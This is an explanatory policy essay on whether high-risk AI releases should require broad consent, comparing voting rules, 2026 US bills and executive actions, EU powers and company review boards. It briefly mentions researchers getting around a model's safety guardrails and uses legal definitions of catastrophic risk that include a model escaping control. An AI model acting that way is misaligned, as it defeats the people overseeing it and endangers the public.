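# Requiring broad consent before high-risk AI deployment

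## The question and the terms it needs

In 2026, the company that builds an AI system usually decides whether to release it. A consent rule would change that by allowing an action only if named parties, or a set share of voters, agree to it. For AI, that could mean a two-thirds vote in a legislature, the agreement of both main parties, or separate agreement from government, scientists and the public. Such rules target high-risk deployments, meaning uses of an AI system where failure or misuse could cause severe harm that is hard to reverse.

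One decision from April 2026 illustrates what a consent rule would have to handle. The AI company Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of severe flaws, nearly all without human steering. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

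Somebody had to decide who could use the model. Releasing it generally would have made the same ability available to criminals and hostile states. Withholding it entirely would have left many flaws undiscovered, and Anthropic expected less careful developers to reach the same capability before long. The company took a middle course and gave the model to Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners, and to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair the flaws first. It had no plan to make the model generally available.

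Anthropic discussed the model with US officials but made the choice itself. It later decided, also on its own, to pause releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough.

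The case for taking such choices out of one company's hands rests on the claim that a consent rule blocks risky discretionary deployments but allows responsive ones. A discretionary deployment is one a developer makes for advantage or profit, where waiting only delays the benefit. A responsive deployment is meant to counter a threat that grows while the decision is pending. The reasoning is that people who disagree about most things will still agree when a danger is real, but not when somebody merely wants an edge. Either result is easy to achieve alone, by banning all risky deployments or by restricting none, but it is hard to get both from the same rule.

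### Threshold, veto holder and default

The *threshold* is the share or number of votes that a consent rule requires. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) use a general rule in which, with n voters and a threshold α, an option passes if at least αn of them approve it. They leave α open because one setting might call for 90 percent and another for only 40. A *veto holder* is a party that can stop the action by refusing, even if no one else does. A rule can have a high threshold without any veto holders. For example, if 60 of 100 members must agree, no member can block the action alone.

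The *default* is what happens if the required agreement does not come. It gets less attention than the threshold, but it determines the outcome whenever the deciders are slow, split or absent. Two American bills from 2026 have opposite defaults. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed requiring developers to get final approval from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before any public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If the department did not act, the system would stay unreleased.

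In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), law and AI scholar Gillian Hadfield describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House bill that builds on her work. The bill would have independent verifiers test the most powerful models. If a verifier judged a model too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. If no attorney general did so, the model would be released.

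Neither bill would require broad consent. The Sanders–Casar department would be a single veto holder, and the scientific board beside it would only advise.

### Four rules in a 100-seat chamber

"Supermajority", "bipartisan" and "consensus" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably in politics. Suppose party A holds 62 seats in a 100-seat chamber, party B holds the other 38, and every member votes on whether to permit a release.

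A *supermajority* rule counts votes in one body and sets the threshold above one half. At 60 percent, party A can approve the release with two votes to spare, even if all 38 members of party B object. A two-thirds threshold would force A to find five votes in B, but only because of the current split of seats. If A gained five more seats at the next election, it could again approve the release alone.

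*Cross-partisan consent* must include members of opposing parties, whatever the total count. Party A's 62 votes alone can never satisfy it. The rule might require only one defector from party B, or it might require a majority within each party. The second version can be met with 32 votes from A and 20 from B, but that total of 52 would fail the 60 percent test. A cross-partisan rule and a supermajority rule can therefore each pass a release that the other would block.

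*Multi-stakeholder consent* requires separate agreement from several kinds of party, such as government, developer, independent experts and the affected public. The chamber is then only one party among several, and even a vote of 100 to 0 there does not approve the deployment if the expert panel refuses. Each party is a veto holder, though it may decide by simple majority. Under *unanimity*, every voter is a veto holder, so a vote of 99 to 1 is a refusal.

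| Rule | What approval takes | Can party A approve alone? | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority of 60 percent | 60 votes from anywhere | Yes | 41 members |
| Cross-partisan, majority of each party | 32 votes from A and 20 from B | No | 19 members of B |
| Multi-stakeholder | The chamber's majority and a yes from every other party | No | Any one of the other parties |
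| Unanimity | 100 votes | No | One member |

Dong and colleagues explain that a count of approvals is the same whether the 38 objectors are scattered people with mild, unrelated doubts or a cohesive minority that ranks the option near the bottom. They propose the disapproval veto core, which protects such a minority without giving it a veto over everything. A group can block an option if none of its members approves it and all of them rank it low enough. The required ranking depends on the group's size, so a group with 38 percent of the voters must unanimously prefer more than 62 percent of the available options to the one it wants to block.

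Suppose the chamber is considering ten versions of a release, from a full public launch to a trial with a few security teams, and party B votes as one. Party B could block the three versions it likes least. If the only options were release and no release, it could block neither, because it would prefer only half of the options to the one it likes least. The protection works only when the deciders have several versions of a deployment to consider. With Mythos Preview there were at least three (release to everyone, release to defenders, and no release), so party B could have blocked general release if it liked that option least.

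Real proposals tend to be looser than any of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* contains a statement that comes close to multi-stakeholder consent. Tens of thousands of people signed it in late 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The ban would stay until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build such AI safely and keep it under control. The default is therefore a ban, but the threshold is unclear because the statement gives no figure for "broad" or "strong" and doesn't specify who would measure them. It also concerns development, which comes before deployment.

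Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, tried to turn that statement into a working treaty. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval from the treaty's authorities for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. They kept the council small because an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent. So even people who want very strict limits on AI recognize this drawback of adding veto holders.

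Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, not only those with money at stake, so the stakeholders will often be the public at large. They accept that regulators or civil society groups may have to stand in for non-experts. The first collective decision in their scheme is whether anyone should build and deploy an AI system for a given purpose at all, which is the decision a consent rule governs.

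### Consultation

All four rules differ from consultation, which gives people a hearing but no power to stop anything. Bachmann and colleagues point to a framework that ranks public involvement in AI from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. One way to place an arrangement in that ranking is to ask what happens after a refusal. If the developer may go ahead anyway, the arrangement is consultation, however many people took part.

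Anthropic's outside evaluators are a useful test case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how the company voluntarily gave them "employee-like access" to its work. Karpf (2026) had attacked the plan two months earlier in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that bank supervisors can do their job inside a bank because the government requires the bank to have them. He also cited another critic's complaint that Anthropic can revoke any authority that METR, one of the evaluation groups, has over it.

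Karpf may be too gloomy about whether embedded evaluators can stay independent, but he is right about power. An evaluator who can publish a damning report may well change a company's mind. That influence is useful, but it isn't consent. The power to stop a deployment that has already begun is different from both. The US government used such power in June 2026, when it made Anthropic cut off its Fable 5 model days after launch.

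### False approval and false refusal

A consent rule can produce two kinds of mistake. *False approval* means allowing a deployment that should have been stopped, and *false refusal* means stopping one that should have gone ahead. With Mythos Preview, false approval would have been a general release followed by a wave of attacks. False refusal would have been keeping the model from the people who repair operating systems, leaving the flaws for someone else to find.

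Either error can occur with either kind of deployment. A responsive deployment can be so badly built that approving it is a mistake, whatever the threat. Blocking a harmless discretionary deployment is a false refusal, but the loss is small because the benefit is only delayed.

Delay can defeat the purpose of a responsive deployment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a limited time to equip defenders before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. If that is correct, approval after the window closes is little better than refusal. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, goes further and argues that restrictions mostly hurt defenders, who lose access to the better models. Attackers lose very little because they can download open-weight models that are only months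 behind the best, strip out the safety training, and avoid closed models, where the developer would be watching them.

OpenAI sells the models it wants defenders to have, so it has a financial interest in its view of the window. Saxe's argument depends on defenders adopting new tools faster than attackers. He expects this because defenders are more numerous, have more computing power and control the software under attack, but he calls it a hypothesis. If he is wrong about speed, wide release helps attackers more than defenders.

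Making one of the two errors less likely usually makes the other more likely. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out a simple model of this tradeoff for firms choosing projects in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). In the model, two managers judge each project independently, and each accepts a good project with probability g and a bad one with probability b. If both must approve, a good project passes with probability g² and a bad one with probability b². If either may approve alone, the probabilities are g(2 − g) and b(2 − b).

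For illustration, if g is 0.8 and b is 0.3, joint approval lets through 9 percent of bad projects but rejects 36 percent of good ones. If either manager can approve a project alone, only 4 percent of good projects are rejected, but 51 percent of bad ones get through.

This is arithmetic about firms, not evidence about AI, and it has two weaknesses. First, if the second manager copies the first, requiring both approvals changes nothing. Second, the comparison in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, which reaches the same result, assumes that people judge equally well under either arrangement. A consent rule might make them examine projects more carefully. If it raised g to 0.9 and lowered b to 0.2, joint approval would reject 19 percent of good projects and accept 4 percent of bad ones. Both error rates would be lower than those of a single manager at the old accuracy (20 and 30 percent).

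Without such an improvement, the choice comes down to what each mistake costs. Write a for the share of projects that are good, G for the gain from a good one and L for the loss from a bad one. It follows from the 1985 formulas that requiring both approvals does better than accepting either when

(1 − a) × L × b(1 − b) > a × G × g(1 − g).

With the original numbers and as many good projects as bad, joint approval is the better rule whenever L is more than about three quarters of G. For a discretionary deployment, G is small because a refusal only delays it, so joint approval looks good. For a responsive deployment, G is the harm that the deployment would prevent, which can be as large as L or much larger, and joint approval can then be the wrong rule.

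## Who can approve or block an AI release in 2026

Congress has passed no law requiring developers to get permission before releasing an AI model, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI held back a general launch until the Trump administration cleared it. A U.S. consent rule would replace this informal arrangement, which took about five weeks to form.

### From voluntary review to clearance

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), written for clients of the authors' law firm, describes the review process. A developer may ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials decide this with a classified benchmark. If the model qualifies, the developer may submit it for up to 30 days of review before giving it to "trusted partners",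 outside organisations that get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, but the White House withdrew it after technology executives had gathered for the signing.

Formally, only the developer has to agree to a release. The government can examine a model but can't block it, so release is the default. The order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Cooper and colleagues concluded on June 8 that companies could choose when and how to take part.

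Four days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the department used an "is informed" letter after researchers found ways around the models' safety guardrails. With such a letter, the department can require one company to get a licence to export a particular item without first writing a general rule. Export controls are formally aimed at foreigners, but a company that serves the public online can't easily tell which users are foreign, which may be why Americans lost access too.

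Under the letter, those models could no longer be released without approval from the Commerce Department. This requirement was temporary, and Anthropic later resumed general releases.

On June 26, two weeks after the letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview for a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. The company said it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on July 8, according to the chronology in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The twelve-day delay was a minor burden for a discretionary deployment, though security teams outside the chosen group also had to wait.

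In August the White House completed a framework for these reviews and declined to publish it. People who attended the briefings described it to Axios' *Scoop*. The framework covers state-of-the-art closed models that pose national security risks, but it defines neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk". Various officials take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. During the 30 days, developers are supposed to limit their own employees' access to the model and log who uses it.

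The framework leaves out open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. That is a large gap in a review meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A developer can still withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic had to in June.

Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. At its first official meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It has also warned companies against reporting incidents late. In early December, it gave frontier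 developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This leaves open who may refuse a release if an auditor finds a problem.

### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though he accepts that no single step created one. In his view, they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it, without explicit authority from Congress. The export controls are central to his argument because they showed every other developer what the government could do to a company that displeased it.

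Altman's message is good evidence that the request changed OpenAI's plans, but weaker evidence of why OpenAI complied. The company may have feared a letter of its own, but it also had a Defense Department contract to protect and may have shared some of the government's concern about misuse. Still, Conner is probably right about the practice. Hashim and colleagues, who cover AI policy for the newsletter Transformer, read it the same way and think a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

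Conner's deeper complaint is that the administration decides without public rules. It could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, and nobody outside would know. It could also hold up one company's model while clearing a rival's in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but the administration has feuded with Anthropic, including in court over whether the Pentagon may label the company a "supply chain risk".

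In the same article, Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner accepts that somebody should have the power to restrict models but objects to one branch holding it alone. Conner wants Congress to give the executive that power temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

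Congress would find it hard to override a president's decision to block a model. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress has generally been unable to reverse an executive decision without passing a measure that the president can veto. A president could therefore keep a model off the market unless two thirds of each chamber voted to override the veto. This supermajority requirement would favor keeping the model blocked over releasing it.

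Two months later, basic facts about the framework were still missing, including which models it covers, who has access to the document and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

The administration describes its approach as collaboration. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the task force, said in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) that the worst mistake would be to base regulation on "a static set of knowledge", because the rules would soon be outdated and have unintended effects. By October the Commerce Department had completed its voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Kupor and other officials also think that outside audits and direct reports to company boards can achieve much of what regulation would, because of what securities law would then require of the companies.

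Kupor's point about static knowledge is a good argument against writing today's test scores into a statute, but it has little force against a statute that names who decides, how long they have and where a company can appeal, because a better model wouldn't make those rules outdated. The reliance on securities law is also weak, because that law mainly protects investors from being misled, and a company can tell its investors everything and still release a dangerous model.

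The officials involved differ on oversight. According to Curi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged it, while Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who helps lead the task force, is wary of anything that might slow development. But they all work for one president, who can overrule or dismiss them, and Kupor said that on the need to win, "there is no daylight between the president and anyone else". A review by ten such officials may catch more errors than a review by one, but it falls far short of cross-partisan consent.

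### The bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues judged that Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it at the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which dates from July. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models. All three would also let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what happens if officials do not act.

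| Bill | Sponsors | Who can block a release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | The government, by withholding approval | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | The Commerce Secretary | A model that meets the federal standards can go out |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | The government; in the July version, the Commerce Secretary | The model can go out |

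Of the three, only MONITOR has a true consent rule. The developer and the government must both agree, like the two managers in Sah and Stiglitz's model, and silence counts as refusal.

That makes the regulator's staffing very important. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different blueprint, which allows a release to go ahead once the evaluator's deadline has passed. That system works only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. A shortage leads to false approvals under that blueprint, but would lead to false refusals under MONITOR.

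The institute also thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier companies to cover. The other two bills rely on private verification organisations, but the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators would test models before a company used them even internally, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability.

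Most of SAFE's measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halts almost at once. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

The July version of FRONTIER spells out in the most detail how such a mechanism might work, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* lists the steps. The largest developers would each hire a licensed verification organisation. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. A catastrophic risk here means, roughly, a material risk that the model, by assisting with weapons, committing crimes unsupervised or escaping control,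 contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in one incident.

The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for another 90 days on a full written finding. To keep the model off the market after that, the Secretary would have to make a new finding. Release is therefore the default under the bill, both before officials act and after a suspension expires.

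The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order, but neither Congress nor the court would have to agree before an order took effect. The summary lists no similar appeal for people who think the Secretary has wrongly let a model through.

FRONTIER's emergency section would also have been the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the government had defended another letter like June's on those grounds, it would have had to follow the bill's procedure, with its time limits and route to court.

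None of the bills requires agreement across parties or branches before a release. "Bipartisan" describes who sponsors a bill, not who would make decisions under it. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, but a Commerce Secretary from either party could use its powers without consulting the other party. Two other proposals also lack this requirement. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), from September, describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block models.

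A state that required its own approval would become one more veto holder for any developer that wanted to operate there. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties on catastrophic risk. Representative Scott Peters welcomed its uniform standards in a release from the office of Rep. Obernolte, the Republican who then led the bill with Trahan. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act, the draft from which FRONTIER grew, the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws made it harmful on balance. By December all three bills left stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte was no longer formally on FRONTIER.

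Passing any of these bills takes broader agreement than using the powers it would create. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid or override a presidential veto, and until then the current rules stay in place. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found three bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them. The United States therefore already requires much broader consent to create a power to block AI releases than to release an AI.

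### The European Commission

The European Union's AI Act also lets a company release a general-purpose model without the European Commission's prior approval. If the company used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and the company must notify the Commission and meet extra requirements to test the model and reduce its dangers.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can then tell the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a model but cannot block the model.

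The full European Commission decides by a majority of its 27 members, who come from different countries and several political families. Ordering a withdrawal this way takes more agreement than issuing an American export letter. Here too, the need for broad consent helps prevent wrongful blocking. A developer can launch a model without that consent, and the model stays on sale if the Commission cannot reach a majority.

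### Sign-off inside the Pentagon and the companies

The closest thing to a working consent rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, which covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. For most such weapons, three senior officials must approve before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three officials must approve again before the military fields the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Each official can veto the weapon, which stays out of use by default.

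The directive exempts some defensive systems from the senior review, such as human-supervised ones that protect bases and crewed ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks. Other systems have an *emergency route*, a faster procedure with a lower initial threshold that is open only for a limited time or under stated conditions. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, though not the legal one, which reduces the number of approvals from three to one.

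This shows that an organisation can, at least on paper, combine a strict rule for ordinary cases with a quick one for emergencies. It is a limited model for broad consent because all the officials belong to one department and answer to the same president, and the department can rewrite its own directive. Schiff's HALO Act would put safety requirements for AI-assisted lethal strikes into law, including a clear chain of command, according to the Office of Sen. Schiff's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026).

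AI companies also have internal veto holders. In September 2024, OpenAI gave its board's safety and security committee the authority to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. OpenAI kept that power in place when it restructured in 2025, under commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. At Anthropic, under the October 2024 version of its scaling policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough to deploy it.

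A board committee can see test results that outsiders can't, and it can act within days. It also has reason to share management's view of the risks, because both depend on the company's success. Delaware and California make OpenAI's committee harder to abolish, but they don't choose its members or vote on its decisions. The public is in a still weaker position, because the committee has no duty to explain a mistaken approval to the people the model harms.

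### The Statement on Superintelligence

All of these arrangements specify who decides, but the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence does not specify who would judge when its two conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus and public buy-in, have been met.

The statement's supporters come from across American politics. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, names the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice among the signatories. Beyer, who later helped draft the SAFE AI Act, also signed. In the institute's polling, 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo.

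Those 64 percent would meet a three-fifths threshold but not a two-thirds one. If "strong public buy-in" means two thirds, the ban itself lacks it, although the ban would not need it because it is the starting position. Scientific consensus is even harder to define. Somebody would have to decide whether researchers at AI companies count, how many dissenters a consensus allows, and how small the remaining risk must be. Thezvi, who signed, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, though other signatories may want more.

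The best-known objection came from Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, who argued that any workable version of the policy would be far less appealing to sign because enforcing it would require a global body with enormous power. Ball would not have spoken out against a permanent ban, but he objected to the "until proven safe" condition because he could not see how existing research would continue under it.

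Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are much easier to put into practice. Thezvi and several others defended the vagueness because they saw the statement as a way for people to learn how many others share their view, with detailed policy to follow. A later appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, avoided the problem by setting no condition. In it, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

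Tegmark's comparison with child labour works for the ban itself, because legislatures could settle its scope later, as they did with working ages and hours. It works less well for the two conditions for ending the ban. A vague definition of child labour leaves some doubt about sixteen-year-olds, but if the conditions for lifting a ban are vague and nobody has the authority to declare them met, the ban continues however safe the technology becomes. That would suit the signatories who never want superintelligence built, but not those who signed because the statement allowed the ban to be lifted.

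## Which deployments would need consent

A consent rule needs a trigger, the condition that determines which deployments require consent. Without one, a spelling checker would need the same two-thirds vote as a model that can hack into banks. Lawmakers and companies have written triggers based on what a system can do, what people use it for and how much harm it could cause. The triggers below come from disclosure laws, safety regulation and company policy, but a consent rule could borrow any of them.

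### Capability, use and harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, includes a capability trigger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the wording for the top cybersecurity level, "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

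OpenAI applied this definition to its Astra model in the summer of 2026. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for writing attacks, but the company worried that the material had been in its training data. OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported.

The advantage of a capability trigger is that somebody can test for the capability before release. But the trigger ignores who will use the model, even though the same skill can repair a hospital's network or break into it. It also catches only dangers that somebody has thought to test for.

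The EU's AI Act classifies many systems by use instead. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system is "high-risk" if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring and law enforcement. A provider can exempt a listed system by judging that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgement and register the system, and can't exempt systems that profile people. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will not apply until December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

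This trigger fits a hiring filter better than it fits Mythos Preview, which has no single purpose to classify. It also excludes every system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the scale of harm. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI laws, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The FRONTIER Act's definition is nearly the same.

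The words "single incident" exclude harm that adds up across many incidents. Ten thousand separate break-ins costing $200,000 each would do $2 billion in damage, but none would qualify. Nobody can observe 50 deaths before a release either, so SB 53 has large developers set their own thresholds for the capabilities that could pose such a risk. In practice, this replaces the harm trigger with a capability trigger that the developer defines.

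The most workable combination is probably to let capability decide which models need consent and use decide what the consent covers.

### One approval or many

Bachmann and colleagues argue that each use of a general-purpose system needs separate authorisation, because people commonly repurpose AI and may accept a system for one purpose but not another. They treat each authorisation as an independent decision.

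The proposed procedure is more demanding than a yes-or-no vote. Before development, stakeholders agree on what to measure and what score the finished system must reach. For a hiring filter, that could be a maximum level of bias. The proposed methods for settling on a number are based on the median, which limits the influence of extreme or tactical demands. If five groups propose maximum error rates of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 percent, the median is 3, and the last group can't change it by asking for 90. Choosing the measures and the numbers together, with guarantees of fairness, is still an open problem.

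Separate authorisation would stop a developer from winning consent for a harmless use and then selling the model for a dangerous one, but it would also require more decisions. On September 29, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's safety documentation. Dots would need their own approval if every use required consent, but they might not under a trigger based only on capability, since OpenAI built them on abilities that its models and agents already had.

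The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes a middle course by requiring a developer to publish a new report when it makes a "substantial modification". This means a significant change in how it deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. The definition is close to circular, and the bill leaves the Commerce Department to write the criteria. A consent rule could still use the idea by letting consent cover a class of use, such as security work by vetted teams, so that a developer would need new consent only to go beyond that class.

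### Discretionary or responsive?

The deciders also need a way to tell responsive deployments from discretionary ones. They can count a deployment as responsive if the threat it addresses would exist without it, the threat is growing while they decide, and no narrower deployment would meet it. If a narrower deployment would meet the threat, only that version is responsive, and the rest is discretionary.

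| Deployment | Does the threat exist without it? | Does it grow during the decision? | Would something narrower do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for selected defenders | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| A release to match a rival's | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually |
| An AI targeting system in wartime | Usually | Yes, during fighting | Often |
| An internal model that speeds up AI research | Usually not | Only if rivals are racing | Usually |

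Project Glasswing, Anthropic's April 2026 release of Mythos Preview to selected defenders, comes closest to a responsive deployment because the software flaws already existed. According to Anthropic, one flaw in the video software FFmpeg was 16 years old and sat in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. A critic could reply that old flaws became urgent only because companies like Anthropic built models that find them cheaply. But Anthropic was not the only company to do so. Simon Willison, a software developer who supported the restricted release, noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding vulnerabilities.

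Anthropic's prediction that the capability would soon spread has also held up. Five months after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release of Astra, the first model the company had rated Critical.

People disagree most about whether Glasswing was the right size. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a June post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that it was too small and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos to everyone soon after training it. According to the post, the model posed little risk of global catastrophe, and a public release would have helped more defenders and shown society what AI could do, while a limited release misses most of those benefits.

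That argument is stronger for small defenders than for the makers of operating systems, who were already in the project. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Their need is a reason to add more defenders, but meeting it doesn't require giving attackers access too.

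**A release justified by a rival's release** is harder to classify. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another lab released a high-risk system (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab*, 2025). The rival's model may well be dangerous, and more so as more people use it. But a second risky model counters that danger only if it helps somebody defend against the first, and releasing it just to defenders would usually be enough. Losing customers to the rival is not the kind of threat that counts here. Someone who thinks the real danger is a careless company taking the lead will disagree, and may see a general release as the only way to keep a safer developer competitive. If the deciders accept that argument, however, any lab can use a rival's release to justify its own.

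**In wartime**, a government can argue for deploying without consent because the enemy is a threat whatever the army deploys and can gain ground while a committee meets. That argument is weaker for a government that started the war, since it could remove part of the threat by stopping. The main dispute is over which systems to exempt. A system that intercepts incoming missiles may be enough to meet the threat, without one that also proposes targets in a city. The Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons similarly exempts some defensive systems from senior review.

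*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite presumption. It would let institutions veto the transfer or deployment of AI research on predefined grounds, including a credible prospect of military integration. An army's need would then be a reason to use the veto. Existing triggers err in the other direction, because the EU's use-based rules exclude military systems and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

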